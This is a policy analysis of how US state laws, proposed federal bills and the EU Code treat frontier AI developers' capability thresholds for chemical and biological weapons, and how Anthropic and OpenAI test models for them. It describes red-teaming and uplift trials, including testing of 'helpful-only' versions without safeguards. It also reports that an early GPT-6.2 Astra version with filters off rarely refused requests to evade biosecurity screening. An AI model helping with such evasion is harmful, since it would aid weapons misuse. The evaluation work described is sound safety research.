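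Anthropic's June 2026 proposal for legislation leaves chemical weapons off its list of priority risks. The *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026), written mainly for the US federal government, recommends requiring the largest developers to test their models, publish risk reports and engage independent evaluators. These duties focus on four "enumerated" risks: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could accelerate the other three.

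Anthropic chose these risks because it thinks frontier models could plausibly enable severe, hard-to-reverse harm in the near term. It treats biological threats as unique because a released agent can replicate, spread between people and evolve, so a small release can grow into a large one without further action by the attacker. It expects the list may need to change as understanding of AI capabilities improves.

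Anthropic also recommends a definition of catastrophic risk in line with SB 53's, which covers all four kinds of weapon. If a model materially contributed to a chemical attack large enough to meet the definition, the developer would have to report it as a critical safety incident. But the proposed testing duty would not have required the developer to check beforehand whether the model could help with such an attack. The government agency in the proposal also could not act on a finding of significant chemical risk, because its power to act on a high level of risk covers only the listed categories.

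| Text | Biological | Chemical | Radiological and nuclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, amended RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, version 2 | Thresholds, with priority in testing | Thresholds, with biological tests as indicators | Research category |
| OpenAI's compliance document | Risk tiers | Risk tiers | Named, with threat models still in development |
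| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4 | Thresholds | Thresholds | No weapons threshold |
| Anthropic's June 2026 proposal | Enumerated risk | In the recommended definition only | In the recommended definition only |

The best argument for concentrating on biology is that a contagious agent could kill millions of people, and no chemical attack by a small group is likely to kill nearly as many. Good evaluations also require scarce experts. Anthropic acknowledges that there is not yet a mature system of independent evaluators, so a law that demanded equally thorough work on every kind of weapon might produce four mediocre assessments. A short list would also be easier for an agency to enforce consistently.

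The historical record counts somewhat against this argument if the purpose is to prevent harm on the scale SB 53 describes. Of the two attacks compared earlier, only the chemical one meets the statutory figure. Two cases can't establish which weapon is more dangerous, and past attacks are a poor guide to a pandemic that has never happened. But the chemical attack does show that such weapons can cause the minimum harm set by California's legislature. A list designed around pandemics may therefore miss risks covered by a definition that starts at 51 casualties.

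Anthropic's reason for singling out biology doesn't apply to every biological weapon. Anthrax, for example, does not spread between people, so in that respect it is more like a chemical weapon than a pandemic virus. The proposal still covers anthrax because its category includes all biological weapons. If non-contagious biological weapons are dangerous enough to test for, leaving out chemical weapons needs another reason, such as fewer likely deaths or less help from AI models. Anthropic's general criteria could provide one, but the proposal does not apply them to chemical weapons.

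Biological tests would not reliably detect chemical weapons capabilities, since a model can be better at chemistry than at biology. Anthropic's policy still has a threshold for chemical weapons, so the duties it proposes for the whole industry are narrower in this respect than its own voluntary practice.

The omission of chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons would matter more if a federal law replaced the state ones. Anthropic opposes such preemption unless Congress enacts a rigorous regime at least as strong as the strongest measures in Anthropic's proposal, and even then would limit it to specific functions, such as testing models for catastrophic risk. But a federal law that copied the list of four risks and took over testing could displace state requirements that now cover the omitted weapons. Congress could avoid this by adding those weapons to the list, or by letting states regulate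 any risk that the federal tests did not cover.

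## How developers decide that a threshold has been reached

Developers use indirect evidence to judge whether a model would help a novice make a biological weapon, because testing this directly would be dangerous and illegal. Since May 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have often judged that they could not rule out that a model had reached the lower threshold, and have applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution.

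### From threat model to judgment

Evaluators start from the threat model, divide the path to an attack into stages, and look for the stages where a person without expert help would probably get stuck. OpenAI and its partner Gryphon Scientific used this approach to write questions covering five stages of creating a biological threat. The questions test tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people usually learn in a laboratory because nobody has written it down.

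Evaluators must also choose which version of the model to test. Models with safety training refuse some of these questions, which makes them look less capable than they are. Anthropic therefore ran much of its biological testing of Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026) on a "helpful-only" version without safeguards. OpenAI counts each refusal as a success when deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold, according to its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). A system card is the document a developer publishes with a new model to describe its abilities, tests and safeguards.

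Much of the early evidence comes from proxy tests, which are automated exams on harmless skills that an attacker would also need. OpenAI gave GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, four of these tests in biology. One required correcting errors in common laboratory procedures, and every model OpenAI tested scored below the median of 42 percent among 19 scientists with PhDs. On 350 virology questions, however, every model scored above the expert median of 22.1 percent.

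In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from the model and then rate the help they get. Anthropic's reviewers score uplift from 0, for nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search, to 4, for rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. The biologists who tested Mythos 5.1 gave it a median score of 2, meaning it saves an expert meaningful time. Two chemists found it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it 0. With so few reviewers, replacing one could change the result considerably.

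Uplift trials take the most effort. Anthropic sometimes omits them for models that don't advance the frontier.

Finally, the company weighs all the evidence together. OpenAI describes this step as a "holistic judgment" that also considers how sound each test was. Anthropic looks at the version it plans to release and at the trend across earlier snapshots of the model. When the safeguards for a threshold are already in place, Anthropic may spend less time determining whether a model has crossed it. This is a sensible use of scarce experts, but it means the company may never establish whether a particular model can significantly help novices.

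### Why proxy tests can only rule a threshold out

OpenAI writes in its compliance framework that some tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but that passing them does not establish that it has. Each test covers one skill that the dangerous task requires, so a model that lacks the skill can't provide the full help, but one that has it may still lack something else the task requires.

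OpenAI applied this reasoning to cybersecurity when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. It considered strong results on three tests necessary but not sufficient for High, because the tests left out much of what makes a real attack difficult, such as active defenders. The model passed all three. OpenAI wasn't certain that the model had reached High but could no longer rule it out, so it treated the model as High.

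A model's failure on a test shows that it is below a threshold only if the tested skill is necessary for making a weapon. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025), Brent and McKelvey dispute that tacit knowledge is necessary. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who completed the complex chemical work needed to build an explosive, and argue that relying on tacit knowledge as a barrier may create a false sense of security. If they are right, a model could do poorly on tacit-knowledge questions and still be dangerous. One case involving an explosive is limited evidence about biology, but OpenAI acknowledged in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) that its assessments rest on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would make a biological weapon.

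The test must also draw out everything the model can do. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside critique, questions one of Anthropic's automated tests for this reason. It estimates that the human participants had between two and ten times the resources of the model, whose computation was limited. A low score under those conditions may reflect the limit on computation more than the model's ability. OpenAI tries to account for this problem by treating each measurement as a lower bound on what users might later achieve.

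As models improve, they pass more of the proxy tests, so fewer tests can still rule out the lower thresholds, and developers have turned to harder research tasks. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes an exploratory test of GPT-6.2, which OpenAI released in November 2026. The test used 21 unpublished results from seven academics, and the model had to predict whether each experiment would support a hypothesis. Another exploratory test measured how much of a simulated laboratory workflow GPT-6.2 Astra, the flagship version, could carry out alone. That ability is relevant to the automated route to Critical, although a simulation can't show how well the model would operate real equipment.

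### Trials with people

Anthropic ran a trial in 2025 in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed rubric. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) lists no such trial for the six other developers it covers, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

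A trial of this size can detect only large effects, and it measures how well people plan, though someone who plans well may still fail in the laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) therefore tested people in a real laboratory for *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models as well as the internet. The other 76 had only the internet, with AI tools blocked.

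Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants attempted five tasks that together modeled the work of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. They received safety training and a short course on using AI models but no technical instruction, and they had to choose their own materials from an inventory. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group each participant was in.

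The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 participants with AI did so (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The difference is far too small to suggest that AI lowered people's performance.

Other results tended to favor the AI group. It had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, with the largest difference in growing cells, where 68.8 percent succeeded compared with 55.3 percent. That difference fell just short of statistical significance, but it was significant among participants who attended nearly every session, at 79.7 percent compared with 62.5 percent. Hong and colleagues also divided the work into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, more people in the AI group completed the step.

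Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a statistical model after the trial and estimated that AI raised the success rate on a typical task about 1.4-fold. The 95 percent credible interval, the range of most plausible values under the model, runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI slightly lowering the success rate or more than doubling it.

The trial had too little statistical power to settle the question because far fewer people succeeded than the researchers had expected. They had planned for success rates of 18.8 percent without AI and 40.4 percent with it. At the rates they observed, a trial of this size had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The finding of "no significant difference" is therefore weak evidence that AI provided no help.

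The models also often gave participants incorrect genetic sequences and materials, and both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model. Participants who used the models more did not do better at growing cells. Someone who can't recognize a wrong answer may gain little from a model that scores well on expert questions.

This matters for the designations because the AI group could use Claude Opus 4 and, for the last two weeks, GPT-5, without safety classifiers. Their developers had put both models under stronger safeguards because they might help novices. The trial did not test either company's threshold directly, however. It supplied the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks, which made success easier than in a real attempt. But it barred participants from studying at home and lasted only eight weeks, while Anthropic's threshold at the time allowed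 for up to a year of work.

Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate, and models have improved greatly since then. Some newer exercises involve experts and address the upper thresholds. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic paired each of five PhD biologists with a specialist in using AI models and had each pair spend 16 hours planning how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. The plant disease specialists scored slightly higher than the general microbiologists, but graders couldn't reliably tell the two groups' plans apart.

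Anthropic ran a similar exercise with Claude Mythos 5.2 in two other scenarios, and Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Graders estimated that the teams' work would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, up from 8.4 days for Claude Opus 5.5. No report scored higher than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The time savings are graders' estimates, so they are weaker evidence of uplift than a comparison with a group that had no model.

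### The main designations

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3. The company reported in the *System card* for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic, 2025) that it could not rule out the level of uplift that called for those protections. In an interview that Longterm Wiki reproduces, Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said the model had been more effective than earlier models at advising novices on how to produce biological weapons. He also said the company's modeling suggested that a user might be able to make a dangerous virus.

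In June 2025, OpenAI placed its o3 model below the High threshold in biology but predicted that upcoming models would reach it. In July, it made its first High designation in biology, for ChatGPT agent, as a precaution. In August, it gave GPT-5's reasoning model the same precautionary designation. OpenAI describes the threshold as meaningfully helping a novice "to create severe biological harm", according to a copy of its explanation at ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to company documents.

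Developers have tended to apply these designations to later models as well. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in biology, as it had the other models in the GPT-5 series. Anthropic wrote that it was difficult to say with full confidence whether any model passes CB-1, the threshold for non-novel weapons. It treated Mythos 5.1 as having reached CB-1 because the model was generally more capable than earlier models that Anthropic had treated the same way.

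Anthropic's harder decisions now concern CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons. Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 fell below it, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced threat actors.

Anthropic made that assessment after it rewrote CB-2 in May 2026. The assessment's wording is close to the old version of CB-2, which required a model to "significantly help" threat actors such as expert-backed teams. Mythos 5 might therefore have crossed the old threshold, but that threshold also required a novel weapon far more destructive than COVID-19, and Anthropic's sentence doesn't specify the weapon.

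Anthropic considers the rewrite a clarification. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* reproduces a passage from the Claude Opus 4.8 card in which Anthropic wrote that its past arguments for why models fell below the old threshold would also work for the new one. That would be expected if the new threshold is harder to reach, and it does not show whether a model below the new threshold would have crossed the old one.

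Anthropic has given fairly consistent reasons for keeping later models below CB-2. Mythos 5.1 had few novel ideas, poor strategic judgment and poor technical calibration, and it made mistakes that only people with significant expertise would catch. Anthropic still restricted access to some of the model's advanced biology capabilities, as it had with Mythos 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, treats that model as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. The model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and had not improved on several of the weaknesses that kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2.

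Anthropic reached the same conclusion about CB-2 for Mythos 5.2, released on November 9, after finding that the model overestimated how novel its ideas were and made subtle but pervasive errors of judgment. Mowshowitz agreed with the decision but asked what score would have changed it, and doubted that the method would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. The outside review of Mythos 5.1 also agreed that the model probably fell below CB-2, but criticized Anthropic for relying on subjective ratings from a few experts and for disclosing no independent assessment of the chemical and biological risk.

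OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High in biology and chemistry, and Critical in cybersecurity, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate sections for the tests for the High and Critical thresholds in biology.

OpenAI also gave SecureBio, an outside biosecurity group, access three weeks before the release. In its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio found mixed changes from earlier models and no "distinct step change in biological capabilities". It also found that an early version, with its external filters turned off, rarely refused requests in a test about evading biosecurity screening. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every such request. Versions with the full production safeguards had refused throughout, so the problem was in one layer of protection.

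### Does a precaution show a foreseeable and material risk?

Under SB 53 and the matching laws in New York and Illinois, a catastrophic risk must be foreseeable and material. If a High or ASL-3 designation were enough to show that a risk is both, many leading models since mid-2025 would pose a catastrophic risk by their own developers' account. Regulators could use the designations to question a developer who claimed there was no such risk, though SB 53 would not prohibit the models' release.

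The companies don't state their findings in statutory terms. Anthropic assessed Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 under both its voluntary policy and its compliance framework, but stated the results as CB-1 and CB-2. It did not say whether either model created a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. OpenAI repeats the words "foreseeable and material" in its compliance framework, but its designations use the High threshold. A court would have to work out what a designation implies about the statutory risk.

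The designation is strong evidence that the risk was foreseeable. A developer that has described a danger, tested for it and built safeguards against it can hardly argue that nobody could have anticipated it. OpenAI's June 2025 forecast and Kaplan's interview are further evidence that it was foreseeable, as is Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026), which includes biological misuse among the activities the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

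Whether the risk is material depends on the likelihood of misuse and the effectiveness of safeguards, as well as on capability. Suppose a developer thinks there is a one-in-five chance that its model can enable novices to make a weapon. Suppose also that, if the model has this capability and no safeguards, there is a one-in-fifty chance that someone will use it in an attack large enough to meet the statutory figure. The overall risk is then one in 250. Safeguards that prevent nine out of ten such attacks would reduce it to one in 2,500. The designation shows only that the developer did not consider the chance that the model has the capability negligible.

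A developer could therefore argue that "we cannot rule it out" describes the limits of its tests. It could also argue that the designation concerns the model before safeguards, while the law concerns the risk that remains after them, and that treating precaution as an admission would discourage companies from being cautious. Partly for this last reason, American courts generally don't allow safety improvements made after an accident to be used as proof of negligence. That rule wouldn't cover a designation made before any harm, but a judge might find the reasoning persuasive.

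The state could reply that risk includes uncertainty, so a one-in-five chance that a model has a dangerous ability may be material even if the developer thinks the model probably lacks it. It could also point out that safeguards sometimes fail or don't apply. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month gap, from May 2025 to April 2026, in the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons. A designation based on the model's capability without safeguards would have better reflected the actual risk in those chats, although the contractors may have been much less likely than the public to misuse the model.

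Developers can also apply different safeguards for different customers, so a single designation can cover different levels of risk. Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has strong biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organizations doing beneficial biomedical or cybersecurity research can apply for Mythos.

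A precautionary designation by itself is therefore good evidence of foreseeability but weak evidence of materiality. A developer's statements about the risk that remains after safeguards are better evidence of materiality. Anthropic wrote of Mythos 5.1 that its protections made catastrophic risk from known chemical and biological weapons "low, but still not negligible". In Anthropic's voluntary policy, "catastrophic" generally means something much worse than 51 casualties, so the risk of an attack causing at least 51 casualties must be at least as high. A regulator could reasonably cite Anthropic's statement as evidence of a material risk, though a court might not consider a low risk material.

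The red-team ratings may also help in applying SB 53's weapons clause, which requires "expert-level assistance". Anthropic's rubric describes a score of 3 as "Expert-level" guidance, comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist. Two of the chemists rated Mythos 5.1 at about that level, though the third strongly disagreed. The two chemists' ratings aren't legal findings, but they address the statutory wording more directly than the CB-1 designation does.

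The weapons clause might also cover a model its developer has placed below CB-2. Mythos 5 is similar to the hypothetical collaborator for specialists described earlier, because Anthropic thought it could significantly uplift well-resourced actors but judged that it had not reached CB-2.

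## What the laws require of a developer's thresholds

SB 53 requires every large frontier developer to publish its capability thresholds and follow the document that contains them, but it does not set the level of any threshold. Under section 22757.12(a) of California's Business and Professions Code, which AGORA reproduces, the developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework describing its approach to ten subjects. One of them, in paragraph (a)(2), is defining and assessing the "thresholds used by the large frontier developer" to decide whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk.

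Under SB 53, companies that have trained a frontier model but have annual revenue of $500 million or less do not need a framework, so they have no duty to set a threshold even if their model is dangerous. They only have to publish a short report for each model, with details such as its release date and intended uses.

### What the threshold clause settles

The clause is written as if a large developer has thresholds. Paragraph (a)(3) requires the framework to describe how the developer applies safeguards based on the results of its threshold assessments, which would make little sense for a company without thresholds. A company might still try to comply by stating that it uses none. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gave that reading some support in September 2025, when it summarized the bill as requiring developers to explain "whether and how" they assess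 catastrophic risks.

The thresholds must also relate to catastrophic risk as the statute defines it, which includes help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It is less clear whether a developer needs a threshold for each kind. A company with thresholds for biology and chemistry could argue that its approach to radiological weapons is to study them until it can set a threshold. The clause requires the developer to describe its approach, so this might be enough.

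Each developer sets its own threshold. Suppose one company's threshold is met when a model raises novices' chance of making a known weapon from 2 percent to 5 percent, while another's is met only when a model lets most novices succeed. Both could comply with paragraph (a)(2), but the second company would have to strengthen its safeguards much later and would find it easier to keep its promises.

SB 53 also leaves the choice of tests to the developer, so a company can rely on automated exams without running an uplift trial. Under paragraph (a)(4), the framework must describe how the developer reviews the adequacy of its safeguards before deploying a model or using it extensively inside the company. The statute does not define adequacy or state how much risk may remain.

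California's attorney general could argue that the clause's purpose implies a minimum standard for thresholds. If a model far below a company's threshold could pose a catastrophic risk, the threshold does not identify the capabilities it is supposed to identify. This argument is reasonable, but the words "used by the large frontier developer" suggest that the legislature wanted a description of the company's actual practice, good or bad.

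The state may find the ban on false statements more useful. A developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk. If a company wrote that models below its threshold were safe, while its own tests suggested otherwise, the state could challenge the statement without proving that the threshold was too high. The ban exempts statements that are reasonable and made in good faith, so the state could use it more easily against a developer that is dishonest about its threshold than against one that only sets the threshold too high.

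### Best practices, reports and revisions

Paragraph (a)(1) requires the framework to describe how the developer incorporates national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". This could discourage unusually lax thresholds. The largest developers had broadly similar thresholds for help to novices by May 2025, and a company with a much weaker one would have to explain how it had taken the consensus into account. However, the consensus comes from the companies the law regulates, so if they all relaxed their thresholds, paragraph (a)(1) would give the state little reason to object.

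The legislature found that frontier AI frameworks are an industry best practice, but that not all developers report consistently or sufficiently, and that the public needs "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". SB 53 makes the reporting mandatory and standardizes the subjects that a framework covers, but two companies can still define a dangerous level of help so differently that nobody can compare their results.

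When a large developer deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and how much outside evaluators took part. It can put these in a system card, as the main developers were already doing. Readers should learn whether the company thinks the model has crossed a threshold, though a summary may lack the detail they need to check this. The developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. These summaries are exempt from public records requests.

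A developer may also redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. A developer could presumably redact a list of dangerous capabilities, like the confidential one that Anthropic's 2025 threshold relies on. Withholding such a list is sensible because it might help an attacker, but it can leave the public part of a threshold quite vague.

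Developers must review their frameworks at least once a year and may change them at any time. After a material change, they have 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. SB 53 sets no standard for the justification, so a one-line reason like the one Anthropic gave for rewriting CB-2 in its voluntary policy would probably be enough. The 30-day window could also let a company raise a threshold on June 1, release a model under it on June 10, and publish the change on July 1. The report accompanying the release would make this hard to hide, but SB 53 does not clearly forbid it.

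The state has no scheduled review of whether companies' thresholds are good enough. The Department of Technology's yearly review covers only which models and developers the law applies to. In that review, the department must consider international standards, scientific developments and whether outsiders can verify a definition. Those criteria would be just as useful for reviewing capability thresholds or the definition of catastrophic risk, but the legislature left both out of the review.

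### How the clause took shape

The version of SB 53 that reached the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection in July 2025 required developers to describe their tests and safeguards in a "safety and security protocol" (the earlier name for the framework), but it did not mention companies' thresholds. In its analysis that month, the committee argued that the public might not learn enough from this about what the models could do. It cited OpenAI's April 2025 warning about biological threats and a Google report that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early warning threshold for cyberattacks. The committee also thought outside experts could test models against published thresholds and check what the developers had reported.

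Senator Wiener accepted amendments that put thresholds into the bill. Some survived, but lawmakers weakened or removed others by September.

| Subject | July 2025 draft with the committee's amendments | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Detail required | Describe each subject "in specific detail" | Describe how the developer "approaches" each subject |
| What a threshold identifies | A dangerous capability or a catastrophic risk | Capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk |
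| Response when a model reaches a threshold | State the actions planned for each threshold | Describe how assessment results affect safeguards |
| Report at release | State whether the model reached a threshold, and explain the reasoning | Summarize the assessments and their results |
| First time a model reaches a threshold | Tell the attorney general | No separate report |
| Outside checks | Annual audits from 2030 | Describe how the developer uses third parties |
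| Duty to follow the document | "Implement" it | "Implement" and "comply with" it |

Outsiders could have compared a company's threshold with the separate definition of "dangerous capability", which covered a model's capacity to give expert-level help with a CBRN weapon and set no minimum amount of harm. If a company's threshold required most novices to succeed, critics could have pointed out that a model might give expert-level help long before that. They can still argue something similar from the weapons clause, but they must now also show that the capability could lead to harm above the statutory amount.

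For example, a model might give expert-level help with a crude weapon able to injure only ten people. The July draft would have classified this as a dangerous capability and required the developer to have a threshold for identifying it. The enacted law does not require the developer's thresholds to cover it.

Even before the September changes removed detail and outside checks, the July draft let each developer set the level of its own thresholds. A developer would have had to report reaching a threshold "as defined in" its own protocol.

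According to the committee's September analysis, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups welcomed the less detailed framework but wanted further amendments. They objected that a company might face a $1 million fine for a paperwork error and asked for at least 60 days to correct violations before the state could impose a penalty.

Another September change narrowed the definition of catastrophic risk by excluding losses in the value of equity from property damage. A fall in a company's share price after an attack therefore does not count toward California's $1 billion figure, despite the reference to "intangible property". The FRONTIER Act matches California's law on this point.

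The new words "comply with" make clear that a company must follow its protocol, which the duty to "implement" it probably already required. The final bill thus required companies to say less about their thresholds but bound them more clearly to what they did say. This rewards vague promises, because a company is less likely to break a commitment to "consider appropriate safeguards" than one to withhold a model.

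### Rules that leave less to the company

The release ban in New York's RAISE Act, as first passed, did not depend on a company's thresholds, so a developer could have followed its own protocol and still broken the law. The original act also required independent audits, which the committee's July analysis called arguably the most significant difference from SB 53.

New York dropped the ban in the March 2026 amendment. New York and Illinois now require large developers to publish their own thresholds and follow them, but neither state sets a minimum level. Illinois also requires annual independent audits from 2028. In all three states, a company can start to change what the law requires of it by rewriting its framework.

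The EU's Code of Practice sets more requirements for the thresholds themselves. CBRN risk is one of four that every signatory must address. The signatory must define measurable capability tiers, justify why its use of them keeps the risk acceptable, and leave a safety margin for uncertainty about its tests and safeguards. It may continue developing, releasing or using a model only if it finds the risk acceptable.

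The Code requires at least one tier that the model has not yet reached, and this requirement matters more as models improve. OpenAI has treated its leading models as High in biology since mid-2025, which leaves only Critical above them. If a model reached Critical, the Code would require OpenAI to add a higher tier, while SB 53 would let the company keep a scale that no longer distinguished between its models.

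The Code still lets each company choose where to set its tiers. Its main advantage over SB 53 is that a company must justify that choice as well as describe it, and the European Commission's AI Office can question the justification. The Code also requires thresholds to be measurable, which makes vague ones easier to challenge. For example, the AI Office could reasonably ask how Anthropic measures whether a model can "functionally substitute" for a leading specialist, since the company relies heavily on the ratings of a few experts.

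The FRONTIER Act would go further by giving a federal official power over the content of frameworks. Under the July 2026 U.S. House text, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for frontier AI frameworks and would review them at least once a year. The bill still refers to risk thresholds "utilized by such developer", but the minimum requirements must address that part of the framework. The Under Secretary could presumably require every developer to have a threshold for novices, or to test models against it in a particular way. It is less certain that the Under Secretary could set a threshold's level, and a developer would probably challenge an attempt to do so in court.

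The July text would also require large developers (those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years) to have an annual audit of whether they had followed their own frameworks. Very large developers (those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period) would also have to hire a licensed verifier to judge whether the framework was good enough. An auditor who checks only compliance would have to approve a company that faithfully followed a useless threshold, but a verifier could report that the threshold was useless.

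To get a license, a verifier would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and submit a plan of its tests and methods. The Under Secretary would have to find every part of the plan adequate. The verifier would report at least every six months and recommend corrections. The developer would have 14 days to reply, and the verifier would give an opinion on whether the planned changes were sufficient. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend or restrict the model.

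The verifier's power over less urgent problems is harder to assess. Rejecting a recommendation is not on the list of violations, although the Under Secretary's regulations must address when corrective action is mandatory. The developer would also choose and pay its verifier, which gives verifiers a reason to be lenient. To counter this, the bill sets rules on conflicts of interest and requires the government to revoke a verifier's license if models it approved turn out to be inadequately protected. However, the bill also makes verifiers immune from lawsuits over catastrophic harm except in cases of willful misconduct, which weakens another incentive for care.

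Verifiers would apply a test that has no equivalent in the state laws. Under this test, safeguards are sufficient if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of each. A model that created a one-in-10,000 chance each year of an attack that kills 100,000 people would cause an average of ten deaths a year. It would pass easily if it were also likely to save a thousand lives a year by speeding up medical research.

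This test at least requires someone to decide how much risk is acceptable, and a developer could no longer treat crossing its own threshold as the end of the analysis. But the test sets no upper limit on risk, so a sufficiently useful model could pass despite a very high chance of catastrophe. Read literally, the test also wouldn't require the developer in the example to add a cheap safeguard that halved the risk, because the benefits already outweighed the risk. The benefits are forecasts too, and a developer has an incentive to be optimistic about them.

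| Rules | Who sets the threshold's level | Test of acceptable risk | Outside judgment of adequacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, and the current New York and Illinois laws | Developer | None | None required |
| RAISE Act as first passed | Developer | No unreasonable risk of critical harm at release | State enforcement of the release ban |
| EU Code of Practice | Developer, with a written justification | Developer's own criteria, with a safety margin | AI Office |
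| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | Developer, subject to federal minimum requirements | Benefits must outweigh catastrophic risk | Licensed verifiers, for very large developers |

Representative Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, has since put forward a revised version, which may differ on these points. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares it with two newer proposals, a draft of the SAFE AI Act and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to run an evaluation system for advanced models and would let the government block dangerous ones. MONITOR would require approval before every release. Hashim and colleagues consider FRONTIER the least prescriptive of the three.

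None of the three bills would override stronger state laws. This is a change from July, when Ripon Advance reported that the FRONTIER Act was supposed to set uniform national standards. If the FRONTIER Act became law in this form, a developer might have to satisfy both the federal minimum and California's threshold clause. SB 53 lets the state accept an equivalent federal rule in place of its own incident reporting, but it has no similar provision for frameworks. One document could probably meet both requirements.

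### Arguments for and against delegation

Supporters of delegation can point to how quickly the science changes. Anthropic rewrote its threshold for novel weapons twice in the first half of 2026, and developers have had to replace many of their tests as models began to pass them. A numerical threshold written into law in 2025 might now be obsolete. Companies also have the best access to their models and can respond to a new finding within days.

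This is a good argument against putting detailed thresholds in a statute, but a weaker one against letting an agency set minimum requirements and revise them every year. California considered a limited version of the agency approach. The July draft let the attorney general update the definition of a large developer by regulation, but lawmakers replaced that power with advisory recommendations. Companies also revise their thresholds for reasons that aren't scientific. When Anthropic loosened its commitments in February 2026, it mainly cited competition. An agency might well be slow or lack expertise, but it would not be competing to release a model.

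Anthropic supported SB 53 for a related reason. In a letter reproduced in the committee's September analysis, the company praised the bill for relying on disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" in the bill Newsom had vetoed. Anthropic wrote that the requirements would formalize what it and other leading developers already did. It argued that without the law, companies with increasingly powerful models might cut back their safety and disclosure programs to compete.

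SB 53 makes it harder for a large developer to stop publishing a framework, which is a real benefit, but it does much less to prevent the developer from weakening the framework's contents. Anthropic's endorsement is evidence of what one company thought was right in 2025. Anthropic has since proposed much stronger federal rules, so its endorsement should not be read as permanent support for letting developers decide everything.

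Critics of delegation object above all to the lack of a minimum standard. If each company chooses its own threshold, more careful companies take on heavier legal obligations. A developer that promises to stop at a certain capability can be fined for continuing, while a rival that promised nothing can continue freely. Over time, this could make careful companies less willing to commit themselves.

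Defenders can reply that publication itself creates pressure. Customers, journalists and rival companies can criticize a weak threshold, and a court hearing a lawsuit after an attack might treat it as evidence of carelessness. According to SB 53's findings, safety will partly depend on developers taking care in proportion to foreseeable risks. These pressures are probably strongest for well-known companies with reputations to protect. They also depend on outsiders recognizing a weak threshold, which is difficult when it relies on words such as "significant" and "meaningful".

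The other main objection is that nobody independent checks the company's judgment. The committee's July analysis compared self-assessment to letting students grade their own exams. The committee's amendments would have required auditors to check whether a company followed its protocol and whether the protocol was clear enough to support conclusions about safety. The auditors would not have judged the threshold's level, but they could have exposed a threshold too vague to apply. Lawmakers removed the audit requirement in September.

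AI auditing was a young field in 2025, with few standards and limited access to models, according to people who commented on the California expert group's draft report that March. This was a practical reason to wait, and the committee had proposed a start date of 2030 to give the field time to grow.

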